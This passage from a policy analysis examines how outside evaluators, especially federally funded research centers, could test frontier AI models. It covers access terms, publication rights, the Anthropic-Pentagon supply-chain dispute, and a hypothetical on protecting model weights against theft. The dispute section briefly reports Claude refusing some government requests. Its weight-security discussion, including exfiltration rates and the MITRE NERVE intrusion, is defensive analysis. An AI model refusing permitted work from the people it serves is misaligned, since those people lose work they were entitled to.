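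Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that apparently only two of the four groups may talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list. thezvi makes a seemingly more important criticism, that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

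Transluce's six weeks of access look close to AAL-1. METR's access at Anthropic is probably at a higher level, because its staff can see much more of the company's daily work. Neither is near AAL-4, because both developers can still withhold important information.

### The terms side by side

| Tester | Source of money | Bar on competing | Depth of access | Right to publish | Remedy for breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
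| FFRDC under the FAR | Mostly the sponsoring agency | Applies to the center but not its parent | Special access to government and supplier data, but no power over a developer | Agency decides | Sponsor can end the agreement; developer needs its own contract or a trade secret claim |
| CAISI | Federal budget | Not needed, since it sells no models | Unreleased models, often with safeguards reduced or removed | Government decides | Trade Secrets Act binds federal staff |
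| Executive Order 14409 | Existing federal appropriations | Not needed, since agencies sell no models | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Benchmarking is classified | Trade Secrets Act binds federal staff |
| METR at Anthropic | METR's own funds | None announced | Close to an employee's, without customer data, privileged material or architecture | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute | Binding agreements with Anthropic |
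| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | None announced; the firms do business together | More limited than METR's so far | More limited than METR's so far | Contract with Anthropic |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce, with computing from OpenAI | None announced; OpenAI screens staff for conflicts | Selected models and tests for six weeks | Editorial control, but redactions and nothing on internal-only models | Contract with OpenAI |

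The FFRDC's clearest advantage is its source of funding. Its ban on competing may matter less to developers than the missile companies' experience suggests. Apollo Research offers a monitoring product called Watcher, and OpenAI will let it examine OpenAI's own monitoring systems. Goodfire will use its own software platform to study OpenAI's models. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information cited by thezvi, but Goodfire reportedly declined. An FFRDC's parent could not easily be bought. There is no evidence that Apollo or Goodfire has misused anything it learned, and neither sells a rival to ChatGPT, which is probably why OpenAI accepts them.

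Such ties are harder for the public to ignore, though. A firm that might sell itself or its software to OpenAI has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. The FFRDC rules would require a center to be free of that kind of conflict. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which may address part of the problem. The FAR does not require a cooling-off period.

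Publication is an FFRDC's weakest point in this comparison. A sponsor that wanted the public to believe its center's findings would have to write publication terms like those METR has with Anthropic into the sponsoring agreement, and accept those terms itself.

Private evaluators also contract directly with the developer, so the developer could sue for breach of contract if its secrets leaked. With an FFRDC, it would need a separate agreement to do that. But even METR's $71 million would not cover the loss of a stolen model. The Trade Secrets Act would not cover that loss either, because it punishes the official without compensating the company.

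### Whether evaluators receive weights

No outside evaluator is known to have received its own copy of a closed frontier model's weights, and none of the published terms provides for one. OpenAI gives assessors access to "checkpoints", a term that can mislead because it refers to saved versions of a model's weights from different stages of training. METR's access consists of running these versions and reading their output, which it can do on OpenAI's own computers. Transluce will likewise use devices and infrastructure that OpenAI provides on site.

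CAISI's work in classified settings is the most likely exception, since NNSA's tests of Claude almost certainly required a copy of the weights in a top secret cloud. NIST has not disclosed how developers supply models for CAISI's classified tests. Los Alamos received the weights of o3, but for its own research rather than to evaluate the model.

Developers therefore have little reason to send out model weights for most tests. Even Goodfire, which needs to look inside the models, will embed its researchers at OpenAI. A developer would have to consider transferring weights mainly when the test is secret from the developer, or when the testers need to be sure nobody at the company can watch or interfere.

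## Two proposals to make FFRDCs test frontier AI

FFRDCs play only a small part in testing frontier models today. The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy nonprofit, has published two proposals to expand their role. One would have the Commerce Department found a new FFRDC, the National AI Laboratory. The other would have the Defense Department bring existing FFRDCs into the classified cyber tests that Executive Order 14409 created.

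### A laboratory at the Commerce Department

*A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, from the Federation of American Scientists, begins its case for the laboratory with the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Nearly two-fifths of the plan's recommendations involve the Commerce Department, which the Federation thinks lacks the expertise to carry them out. The laboratory would research how to measure and evaluate AI models, develop methods that international standards could build on, look for security weaknesses in American and foreign models, and advise on export controls. It would also evaluate new models regularly and respond quickly to urgent problems.

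The laboratory could experiment on models that companies had already trained, so it would not have to train a frontier model itself, which can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The computing would still cost millions of dollars a year. This should reassure developers somewhat, since a center that builds no large models has less use for their training methods. Developers would have less reassurance if the laboratory built small models from scratch, which the Federation does not rule out.

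The Federation describes both a prototype and a full laboratory. The prototype, with dozens of researchers and support staff, might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year, about as much as the cybersecurity center that NIST already sponsors. The Federation compares the full laboratory to the Software Engineering Institute, which has roughly 700 staff and an annual budget of about $130 million.

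Hiring is the main reason to prefer an FFRDC to a larger CAISI. According to the Federation, people who join AI companies straight from a PhD often receive twice the cap on most federal workers' pay, and senior researchers receive five times the cap or more. An FFRDC can pay above the cap, but only if its budget allows. A budget of $130 million for 700 people is about $186,000 per person, which must also cover computers and buildings. The prototype might be able to pay more, since $30 million for 60 people would be $500,000 per person before the cost of computing.

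The Federation expects the laboratory to attract top researchers by letting them publish, as well as through pay. It notes that many top researchers have looked for university jobs at drastically lower salaries because they wanted more freedom. Its expectation is plausible if Commerce writes a right to publish into the sponsoring agreement, which would also help with public trust.

Some of the best researchers also own shares in private companies, which complicates hiring them into government. The Federation treats this as one more obstacle that an FFRDC could get around. For a testing center, though, the obstacle is partly a safeguard, because a researcher who owns part of a developer should not judge its models or its competitors' models, whoever the employer is.

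The Federation wants Commerce to establish the laboratory within two years, and it estimates that a new center takes roughly 12 to 18 months from the first public notice to full operation. It gives two examples. The Department of Homeland Security announced a new center in April 2008 and chose MITRE to run it in 2009. Commerce published its first notice about the cybersecurity center in April 2013 and awarded the contract 17 months later, in September 2014. Both examples cover only the time it took to choose an operator, so the estimate for reaching full operation is probably optimistic. The operator would still have to hire testers, get security clearances for some of them and persuade developers to give them access.

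Commerce would also be an awkward sponsor for a safety tester, because part of its job is to promote American exports. The Federation presents the laboratory as a way to get American AI adopted abroad. If the laboratory found that a leading American model gave useful help to someone making a pathogen, it would be reporting a danger in a product its sponsor was promoting. Honest tests should help exports in the long run, since foreign buyers want reliable models, but an official trying to close a trade deal next month may put the deal first.

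### Existing centers as assessors

Mingyan Liu proposed that existing FFRDCs test frontier AI in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, published by the Federation of American Scientists on October 9, 2026. She objects that the director of the NSA can both set the standard for a "covered frontier model" and decide which models meet it. If the agency made a technical mistake, nobody outside the process could catch it.

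Liu proposes that the Defense Department name qualified FFRDCs as third-party assessors. She suggests MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute. An assessor would act as an intermediary between the developer and the agencies, and the agencies would still make the final decision. She also proposes that NIST publish criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that get early access to covered models.

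This arrangement could start much sooner than a new laboratory. Liu concedes that adding a step would take time and money, but these centers already have Defense contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. They have also worked on AI and cybersecurity for the agencies that run the order's tests.

Her model is the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which reviews the security of cloud services that agencies want to use. An outside assessor examines the service, and federal officials decide whether to authorize it. Will (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*, reported in November that the AI company Perplexity was the first to complete a new, faster version of the process at a level close to the old "moderate" one.

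Liu's plan would be much less open than FedRAMP because the order's benchmark is classified. FedRAMP publishes its security requirements, so cloud companies know what they must do and customers can find out what an approval covers. Her plan would improve on FedRAMP's funding, however, because cloud companies normally hire and pay their own assessors, which is the kind of dependence she wants to avoid.

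### Whether the centers have a stake

Liu argues that because sponsoring agreements restrict outside work, the centers do not rely on developers' money "and therefore hold no stake" in whether a model is designated. She is largely right about the money, since businesses fund less than 1% of the research at FFRDCs. But a center can have a stake in a result without taking a developer's money.

In a submission to the White House science office, MITRE (2025) urged the government to invest in "Federal Frontier Labs", where federal researchers would work with commercial AI developers to adapt their models for government use. It also called for a network of AI testing laboratories and recommended using FFRDCs to help start large research projects. An organization can properly recommend work that it would do well. But if the government took the advice, MITRE might find itself assessing a model for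 the NSA while hoping to work with the model's developer on something else. It would then have a reason to keep the developer happy, even if all of its money were federal.

A more serious problem is that the Defense Department sponsors all four centers Liu names, and the NSA is part of that department. The NSA itself sponsors the Center for Communications and Computing. If that center thought the NSA's benchmark was badly designed, it would have to say so to the agency that pays for its work. Liu's plan would take the testing away from the NSA director, but the tester would still depend on the same department.

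The department could benefit from a particular answer, because a designation can delay a model's release while the government has early access to it. An official waiting to buy the model might not want it designated, but one who wanted to try out a powerful hacking tool might. Neither preference would appear in a center's accounts.

Sponsors often do want the truth, however. The NSA has networks to defend, so it has good reason not to underestimate what an attacker could do with a new model. A Defense-sponsored center is probably a good adviser on private technical questions like this. The arrangement is weaker when the same report will affect a company's right to sell its product or is meant to reassure the public.

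### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 the Defense Department wanted Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful uses." Anthropic objected to two of them, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. When negotiations failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, which lets the department keep contractors from using Claude in their work for it. He issued the formal determination on March 3, four days after announcing it publicly.

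The government relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that a federal court in California rejected one designation in August as unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public statements. On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other 2–1.

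The majority found "ample support" for the department's decision, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, and the judges thought the department could reasonably fear that the company would use them to block work the department considered authorized. They had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions but held that its motives were irrelevant. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the government's version of Claude after delivery, but according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the court was satisfied that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. It also cited times when Claude had supposedly refused government requests, although Anthropic had since resolved these issues.

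Those refusals should worry any developer that might let a Defense-sponsored center test its model. Evaluators record what a model refuses to do. If a center reported that Claude consistently declined to help with mass surveillance, Anthropic could cite the finding as proof that its safeguards worked, while the department could cite it as proof of a supply chain risk. The center would have difficulty withholding the finding from the department, because it must disclose its affairs to its sponsor.

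In October, 17 former senior national security officials asked the appeals court to reconsider. They argued that no company can keep a promise to develop its products safely if "any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation" (MeriTalk). The officials were arguing for one side, but they had served under presidents of both parties, and developers other than Anthropic would have the same worry.

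The designation might also prevent a test. All four of Liu's candidates work for the department under contract, and the ruling lets the department prohibit contractors from using Anthropic's products in that work. Testing Claude for the department would seem to count as such a use. The department could presumably grant an exception, but Anthropic would then be giving an unreleased model to an agency that had banned its released ones.

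The dispute is limited evidence about FFRDCs because it concerned what the department could do with a product it was buying, and there is no sign that any FFRDC took part or slanted a finding as a result. The ruling may also be overturned. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that companies now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The administration opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

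Even if Anthropic wins, a cautious developer will remember that the department was willing to do this. A developer on better terms with the Pentagon would have less to fear, but the public would find its test results harder to believe. If a center reported that Claude was dangerous and that a more cooperative company's model was not, many readers would attribute the findings to politics, even if both were correct.

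Secrecy would make that suspicion hard to dispel. Hickok (2026) acknowledges in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that classifying a benchmark keeps adversaries from learning which attacks the government can detect. But the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives the GAO no role. If an FFRDC reported only to the agencies, outsiders would be no better informed.

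### Cuts to federal work

A sponsor can also pressure a center through its budget. In April 2025 MITRE announced it would lay off 442 people in Virginia, after the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting group, claimed to have canceled 11 MITRE contracts worth $28.5 million. JoJack (2025), in *NoVa govcon firm Mitre to lay off 442 employees*, puts MITRE's workforce at 10,000.

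There is no evidence that an agency canceled a MITRE contract because it disliked something MITRE had found. The canceled contracts were with civilian agencies such as the Internal Revenue Service and the National Institutes of Health, and were worth only about 1% of MITRE's 2024 revenue. The cost-cutting group's figures have also contained many errors. MITRE's chief executive, Mark Peters, said some of the layoffs involved consulting work that the organization had drifted into, according to Nextgov's *Industry layoffs mount as cancelled contracts and DOGE efforts take hold* (2025). He was already steering MITRE back toward its FFRDCs.

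The cuts do show how quickly federal work can end for reasons unrelated to its quality. That same month, federal funding nearly lapsed for CVE, the public catalog of software flaws that MITRE runs. Virginia Business reported that a new foundation intended to carry on CVE's mission. Security teams everywhere rely on the catalog, and it still came close to losing its funding, so being useful may not protect an AI testing center either.

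A cut to the Pentagon's own office of operational testing, which checks whether new weapons work as promised, is perhaps more relevant. In May 2025 Hegseth reduced the office's civilian staff from 94 to 30, according to The Washington Times (2025). The newspaper describes this as part of a wider effort to save money, which may be the whole explanation. But an FFRDC asked to give the Pentagon unwelcome news about an AI model would surely have noticed the cut.

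### How a center could keep its distance

An FFRDC's long-term relationship with its sponsor partly protects it when the two disagree. A sponsoring agreement can run for five years, longer than many officials stay in their jobs, and a sponsor that drops a center loses experience it can't easily replace. But the agreement does not fix how much work the sponsor must provide, and Congress usually appropriates the money a year at a time. A sponsor could keep the agreement in force and send its next evaluation elsewhere.

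The government could also choose a different sponsor. MITRE's *Work With Us* lists the Federal Aviation Administration as the sponsor of its aviation center and the Defense Department as the sponsor of the security center that Liu would use. A developer that distrusted the Defense Department might accept a center under a civilian agency, and a center with several sponsors would risk less by displeasing one of them. The September ruling affects only Defense work, so it would not stop a civilian center from testing Claude.

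But every sponsor answers to the same president. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for much of the government, drafted a contract clause that would require AI suppliers to allow "any lawful Government purpose." FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* linked the wording to the Anthropic dispute and described the resulting ban on the company as governmentwide. The draft would also let the government test models for "unsolicited ideological content." The agency was then starting to work on evaluations with CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, so Commerce sponsorship would not necessarily keep a laboratory out of political arguments either.

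Publishing test methods would probably increase public trust more than changing the sponsor. A center could publish its test design before seeing the model, then report its conclusion and how uncertain it was. Private evaluators could repeat the parts that needed no classified information. A sponsor that wanted a different conclusion would then have to overrule its center more or less publicly.

This works less well for the order's cyber tests, because publishing the tasks would help attackers. The agencies could still publish their general criteria and have a second center, under another sponsor, repeat some of the classified tests. If the two centers got similar results, outsiders would have somewhat more reason to believe them. Cleared congressional staff could compare the full results.

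### Competing with private evaluators

An agency may create an FFRDC only to meet a need that existing sources cannot meet effectively, and AI testing already has well-funded private suppliers, including METR and Accenture. The Federation answers this objection briefly, arguing that work in industry and universities is not comprehensive enough for Commerce and that existing FFRDCs have other missions. It doesn't name METR or similar groups, but it suggests that a nonprofit devoted to measuring AI could run the laboratory.

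Commerce could make a better argument from the word "effectively". Private evaluators depend on terms that developers set and on donors who may lose interest, so an agency could reasonably conclude that they cannot promise to keep testing every important model for years to come.

But an FFRDC would need the developers' consent too, as long as testing is voluntary. It would mainly add steady federal money, and Commerce could give some of that to private evaluators instead. They would then depend partly on Commerce, but less than an FFRDC would, since they have other funders. Funding them would also be quicker than waiting 18 months for a new center.

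The laboratory would probably also recruit staff from METR, Apollo Research and CAISI, because it would have a large budget and few people know how to test a frontier model. Developers might then treat the laboratory as the only outside tester they needed, leaving the public with one opinion instead of several. But the laboratory could also train new evaluators and publish methods for everyone to use, which small groups with urgent deadlines have little time to do. The outcome would depend a good deal on whether Commerce told the laboratory to develop methods or to run routine tests that others could run.

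This is a politically bad time to propose a center that overlaps with private business. Gallo lists competition with private firms, "mission creep" and contracts awarded without competition among the issues that interest Congress. DefenseScoop reports that the Pentagon's science office counted almost 90 in-house laboratories, FFRDCs and university centers in a review. A March 2026 report proposed checking whether such organizations duplicate or compete with commercial work. Eric Snelgrove, who contributed to it, told Defense One's *Defense Business Brief* (2026) that private investors probably wouldn't pay for a 20-year research project. By that reasoning, a center that spent decades studying how to measure AI would be easier to defend than one that tested each new chatbot.

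Liu's plan faces a lower legal barrier because it uses existing centers. The Defense Department does not have to show that no private firm could do the job when it gives its own center work within that center's mission. That requirement applies only to requests from other agencies, so it could matter if the Treasury Department or the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which help the NSA build the benchmark, asked a center to run a test for them.

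The need for classified work is a reason to choose an FFRDC over a small nonprofit, which usually has no secure facility and few staff with clearances, and so could not run the order's cyber tests as they stand. Large commercial contractors have secure facilities and cleared staff, and they do classified work for the Pentagon every day. But a contractor may sell an AI company's products or hope to, which is a better reason to prefer an FFRDC to a contractor. For a classified test of a commercial model, an agency needs a tester with clearances and no such business, and far fewer organizations meet both conditions than meet either one.

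This reasoning supports Liu's proposal better than it supports the National AI Laboratory. The order's cyber tests are classified from the start, but the Federation expects the laboratory could do much of its security work without classified information. Private evaluators could therefore do much of that work too.

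## A worked example: handing model weights to an FFRDC

Suppose the Defense Department wants to know whether an unreleased AI model could plan an attack on a military computer network. The example and its names are invented. A developer called Larkfield trained the model, whose weights consist of one trillion numbers, called parameters. The department asks Larkfield to place a copy at Calder Laboratory, an FFRDC that the department sponsors and a private university runs. The test questions are classified, and the department does not want to run them on Larkfield's computers, where the company could record them. Larkfield has no contract with the department but is willing to help if its lawyers can find enough protection for the copy.

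### Authority for the task

The U.S. Code's *Use of federally funded research and development centers* allows the Secretary of Defense to give a center only work that fits the purpose, mission and general scope of effort in its sponsoring agreement. The law exempts a center that performs "applied scientific research under laboratory conditions". Calder might qualify, but the FAR has a similar requirement with no exemption for laboratories. Larkfield should therefore ask to read the sponsoring agreement. The test probably fits if the agreement covers cybersecurity, but if it covers only radar and communications, the department may have to amend it before the test.

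Congress might not hear about the test. The U.S. Code's *Use of federally funded research and development centers* (2019) still required an annual report on the money and staff time spent at every Defense center, but that requirement ended on December 31, 2021.

This law lets the department assign work to Calder but does not oblige Larkfield to supply anything. Larkfield can therefore bargain over every term until the copy leaves its servers, after which it has little bargaining power.

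### Who signs the nondisclosure agreement

Larkfield could give the weights to a Pentagon official, who would pass them to Calder, or it could deliver them to Calder directly. Different rules apply to the two routes.

If the weights go through the Pentagon, the Trade Secrets Act requires the official to get Larkfield's permission before passing them on. The data-access pilot's exception would not help, because it covered only contractors' data and the pilot seems to have ended. The notes in the current U.S. Code refer to it in the past tense.

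Calder would also be subject to a clause in the Defense Department's supplement to the FAR (DFARS). *Limitations on the Use or Disclosure of Government-Furnished Information Marked with Restrictive Legends* (2025) applies when the government gives a contractor technical data or software marked with its owner's restrictions. The owner can sue the contractor directly for unauthorized copying or disclosure, even without a contract between them. This is a much better remedy than anything in the FFRDC rules.

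The clause has stricter terms for a "covered Government support contractor", a firm hired to give the government impartial advice or technical help in managing a program. Such a firm must tell the owner within 30 days that it has used the data, and must sign a nondisclosure agreement if the owner asks. It may not use the data to compete for any contract, public or private. The definition in the Code of Federal Regulations (2020) excludes a firm affiliated with a direct competitor of the program's main contractor. This partly fills the gap left by the FFRDC rules, which exempt parent organizations. But Larkfield is not a contractor on any program, so it is doubtful whether the exclusion would help.

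If Larkfield accepted a "government purpose rights" label on the weights, Calder could use them for other government work and show them to subcontractors. The clause also lets the parties negotiate a special license, which would suit Larkfield better. The license should state that weights count as technical data or software, since the clause protects only those two categories and does not mention weights.

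If Larkfield delivers the weights directly, the clause does not apply, because the government has not furnished them. Larkfield would then rely on the general duty in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) to protect other companies' data. Under the FAR's *Obtaining access to proprietary information*, a contractor that sees such data while advising the government must agree with the owner to protect it as long as it remains proprietary, and to use it only for the purpose the owner supplied it for. The rule was still in the codified regulation in March 2026, though the government has since reopened that part of the FAR.

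This rule could easily leave a developer in a voluntary test unprotected, because it does not cover information "furnished voluntarily without limitations on its use". Larkfield would be a volunteer, so it should get the agreement signed before it sends the weights. If an engineer sent them on Monday and the lawyers finished the agreement on Friday, Calder could argue that the rule had never applied.

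It should also check the agreements itself, because the contracting officer may not have to. The FAR requires the officer to obtain copies and confirm that they are properly signed, but DFARS's *Obtaining access to proprietary information* removes both duties for technical data and software covered by the Defense clause.

Both the university and Calder's director should sign. If Calder is only an operating unit of the university, it may not be able to contract in its own name. The university's signature would also bind the departments that the FAR leaves free to compete. Larkfield could also ask the university to declare every year that nobody has breached any firewall it relies on. This request would be based on the 2025 conflict-of-interest proposal in the Federal Register, which would have required a similar declaration from bidders.

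On balance, Larkfield would do better to deliver the weights directly and copy the Defense clause's remedies into its own agreement. It would then know who had the weights, and its right to sue would not depend on an official attaching the correct label.

### Which staff get access

The Defense clause requires a contractor to bind its employees before they see restricted data. Under a 2013 Defense Department rule, published on GovInfo, a support contractor cannot receive the data until it is legally bound itself. Neither requirement limits how many people may have access.

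Brundage and colleagues suggest sharing the most sensitive information with only part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a restrictive agreement. At Calder, a similar list of people with access would have to include the system administrators, because they can probably copy the weights file more easily than the testers can, even if they never use the model.

Government security clearances would help somewhat, but they are meant to identify people who might betray the country, and a loyal citizen can still own shares in a rival developer. Larkfield would therefore want financial disclosures too.

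The Trade Secrets Act would not cover most of these people. The Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, applies to federal officers and employees and a few others, such as private employees formally assigned to an agency under an exchange program. It does not mention contractors' staff in general. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Protection Of Government Property*, an archived manual for prosecutors, the government must prove that the defendant was a federal officer or employee and knew that the information was confidential.

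In the Pentagon's pilot, researchers had to agree to comply with the Act. If they broke that agreement, they could lose their jobs or be sued, but a private agreement probably can't extend a criminal law to people whom Congress left out. Congress can extend criminal penalties to them itself. The U.S. Code's *Unauthorized disclosure of information* makes it a crime for certain tax contractors and their employees to disclose tax returns, and a similar law could protect model weights.

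Even for officials, the Act is a fairly mild deterrent. The maximum sentence is a year in prison, plus a fine and the loss of the job. TRAC, a group that compiles federal enforcement records, listed two prosecutions for fiscal year 2026 on its page *Disclosure of confidential information generally*. Few prosecutions could mean that few officials leak, or that prosecutors seldom pursue those who do.

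A Calder employee who sold the weights could still go to prison under the federal law against stealing trade secrets, which applies to everyone. That law requires intent, so it would not cover an administrator who carelessly left a copy on an unprotected server. Larkfield would need contract terms to cover carelessness. Washington Technology's *New rules proposed to protect contractor information* (2011) describes proposed acquisition rules that would have required contractors' employees to sign nondisclosure agreements enforceable by both the government and a third party. The government withdrew that proposal, but Larkfield could ask each person on the list to sign such an agreement.

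### What the sponsor can see

Calder must fully disclose its affairs to the Defense Department. The codified FAR does not define "affairs", and neither do the Department of Energy's sponsoring agreements, which use almost the same phrase. Calder's budget, clients and findings are surely its affairs. It is less clear whether a file that belongs to Larkfield counts. A lawyer could argue that the duty lets a sponsor supervise its center without entitling it to a copy of everything the center holds. But Calder's director might not want to make that argument to the Defense Department official who controls Calder's budget.

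The sponsor may also want to use the model. A team that defends military networks might see how well the model performed and ask to keep it for another month. The Trade Secrets Act punishes disclosure, so it would not clearly stop an official from using a model that the department already had. The Defense clause limits what the contractor does with the data, but not what the department does with it.

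Larkfield should therefore ask the department to sign the agreement as a third party. The department would agree that its officials could see the questions, the answers and Calder's conclusions, but could not take a copy of the weights or use the model for operations. Calder would destroy its copy by a fixed date and confirm this to Larkfield in writing. Larkfield should ask for the department's signature before sending anything, so that if the department refused, Larkfield could still withhold the weights.

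According to GAO's 2020 report, *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, the Department of Defense instructed sponsors of its centers to require each parent organization to maintain procedures for protecting sensitive data from disclosure and to train staff on ethics and conflicts of interest. The instructions leave most of the details to the parties.

### Who can publish, and what the public can request

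The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from a federal agency, but its fourth exemption lets the agency withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information obtained from outside the government. Model weights should qualify easily. In a 2019 case about grocery stores' sales, the Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. Larkfield should therefore get that assurance in writing.

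The law covers records that an agency has created or obtained and controls. A file that stayed at Calder and that no official ever received would probably fall outside it, which is another reason to deliver the weights directly.

It is less clear whether the exemption covers Calder's findings. The exemption protects information the government obtained from an outsider, but a finding that the model broke into a simulated network in 30 of 100 attempts comes from the testers. The finding might still reveal something confidential about the product, so lawyers could argue either way. If the department classified the finding, it could withhold it under a different exemption, regardless of what Larkfield wanted.

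The Trade Secrets Act gives uncertain protection against a mistaken release. In its manual, the Justice Department acknowledges wide disagreement about how the Act relates to the Freedom of Information Act. The department tells prosecutors not to charge officials under the Trade Secrets Act for releasing information in a good-faith attempt to comply with a request. In *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a company cannot sue under the Trade Secrets Act, although it can ask a court to review an agency's decision to release its information. A 1987 executive order generally requires agencies to warn the company before a release, which gives it time to seek that review.

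None of these laws gives Calder a right to publish, and Larkfield could easily make matters worse by negotiating a nondisclosure agreement that also covered the findings. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board, and in some cases to regulators, and publishing a summary or redacted version. They would let the company correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions.

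For Larkfield's test, the agreement could give the company two weeks to request redactions of its architecture, training methods and specific ways to bypass its safeguards. Calder would then publish at least its main conclusion, unless the department had classified it. Larkfield gives up a veto under these terms, but a favorable report is worth much more to the company if readers know it could not have suppressed a bad one.

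### Staff who join a rival

Larkfield should worry that a tester will take knowledge of the model's architecture to a competitor. A tester cannot memorize a trillion weights, but could remember how the model is designed. Calder would learn the design because it needs code that arranges the weights into a working model. Anthropic withholds its architecture even from the METR employees who work in its offices, but a developer that sends out working weights can hardly do the same.

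Suppose a Calder engineer studies the design for six months and then accepts a job at a rival developer. The engineer's duty of secrecy continues, at least if the agreement lasts as long as the FAR's rule requires. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets a company sue anyone who misappropriates its secrets, but it doesn't let a court stop a person from taking a job merely because of what they know. Larkfield would need evidence that the engineer was using the secret or threatening to, and that evidence is hard to get when the secret is an idea the rival might have found on its own.

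A ban on joining competitors would be simpler, but California, where many AI companies are based, generally doesn't enforce such bans against employees. Calder could instead arrange a paid waiting period, keeping a departing engineer on its payroll for some months without access to new secrets. That would be expensive, and an engineer offered several times their government-funded salary might leave anyway.

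Limiting who sees the design would work better. One or two engineers could install the model, and the other testers could use it through an interface that hides the code. Calder would then need a long waiting period only for the engineers who installed it. Larkfield should also require them to immediately report any job offer from another developer.

Officials who leave the government pose a similar risk. The tax secrecy law expressly covers former federal employees, but the Trade Secrets Act does not mention them. The agreement the department signs should therefore bind its officials after they leave.

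### After a leak

If the weights appeared on a foreign website, Larkfield would first have to show where they came from, since it has its own copy and may have lent out other copies. It could mark Calder's copy with tiny changes that don't affect the results, though a careful thief might disguise them.

If the copy was Calder's, Larkfield could sue the university under their agreement. If Larkfield had sent the weights through the Pentagon, it could also sue directly under the Defense clause. It might have a separate claim under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, provided it had taken reasonable measures to keep the weights secret. A court might doubt this if Larkfield had sent them to a laboratory without asking how the laboratory would guard them.

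These claims are strongest when an employee deliberately disclosed the weights. If an outsider broke in, the university could reply that it was a victim too. The Defense clause requires a support contractor to take "all reasonable steps" against unauthorized release, and a skilled foreign intelligence service can steal weights from a laboratory that has taken such steps. Larkfield could instead ask the university to accept liability for any theft from its systems, whoever was at fault. Few universities would agree without a limit on the amount.

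The university would not have enough money to cover the losses in any case. Under the Defense clause, the contractor must also cover the government's costs from any claim over its misuse of the data, so the university could owe both the claimant and the government. Recovering damages from a state university would be harder still, because states are immune from many damages suits. The agreement should specify how much insurance the university carries and whether the department will cover losses above that amount.

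At first, prompt notice of a leak matters more to Larkfield than damages. The 30-day notice in the Defense clause covers a contractor's use of the owner's data, not leaks. Larkfield needs to hear of a suspected break-in within hours, while it may still be possible to interrupt the copying. It could also delay the model's release, change safeguards that the thief could study, and warn likely targets.

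### How to guard a terabyte

At one byte per parameter, Larkfield's model takes up one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. A thief could copy it out at one billion bits per second in about 2.2 hours. If Calder limited all outgoing traffic to one million bits per second, the theft would take about 93 days, and the staff would have a much better chance of noticing it. Anthropic announced in 2025 that it was limiting how fast data could leave the systems that hold its weights.

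A slow line would not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a pocket-sized disk, which can easily hold a terabyte. Calder would also have to block the ports on its machines, search people as they left, and require two people to be present whenever anyone handled the storage. National security laboratories already take these kinds of precautions with nuclear secrets.

An attack on MITRE shows why a legal duty to protect data cannot replace security. In April 2024, MITRE disclosed that hackers backed by a foreign state had broken into NERVE, its unclassified network for research and prototypes. They had entered around the start of the year through two previously unknown flaws in Ivanti's remote-access software. They got past the extra login check by hijacking sessions, then used a stolen administrator account to reach the system that ran MITRE's virtual machines. MITRE had followed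 advice from Ivanti and the government on securing the software, but did not notice that the attackers had already moved deeper into the network.

MITRE found no sign that the attackers had reached its main corporate network or its partners' systems. It took NERVE offline, notified those affected and published an account of the attackers' methods so that others could look for them. It also urged organizations to adopt "zero trust" designs, which check every request, even those from inside the network.

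NERVE was an unclassified network, and Calder would presumably keep Larkfield's weights on a classified network with no internet connection. The attack is therefore weak evidence about how safe the weights would be there. It is stronger evidence against keeping them on an ordinary research network, even one run by security specialists. The attackers were inside NERVE for weeks, and had Larkfield's model been there, they could have copied it in an afternoon over a fast connection.

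The Defense Department does not yet appear to have a settled standard that Larkfield could cite. Section 1513 of the fiscal year 2026 defense policy act requires it to develop a framework of "cybersecurity and physical security standards and best practices" for AI, as quoted in Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025). Ferraro, Growley and colleagues (2026) explain that the department must then write the framework into DFARS and CMMC, its program for certifying contractors' cybersecurity. According to Mondaq's *CMMC for AI*, the department finalized CMMC in autumn 2025 and expects to apply it to the whole defense industry.

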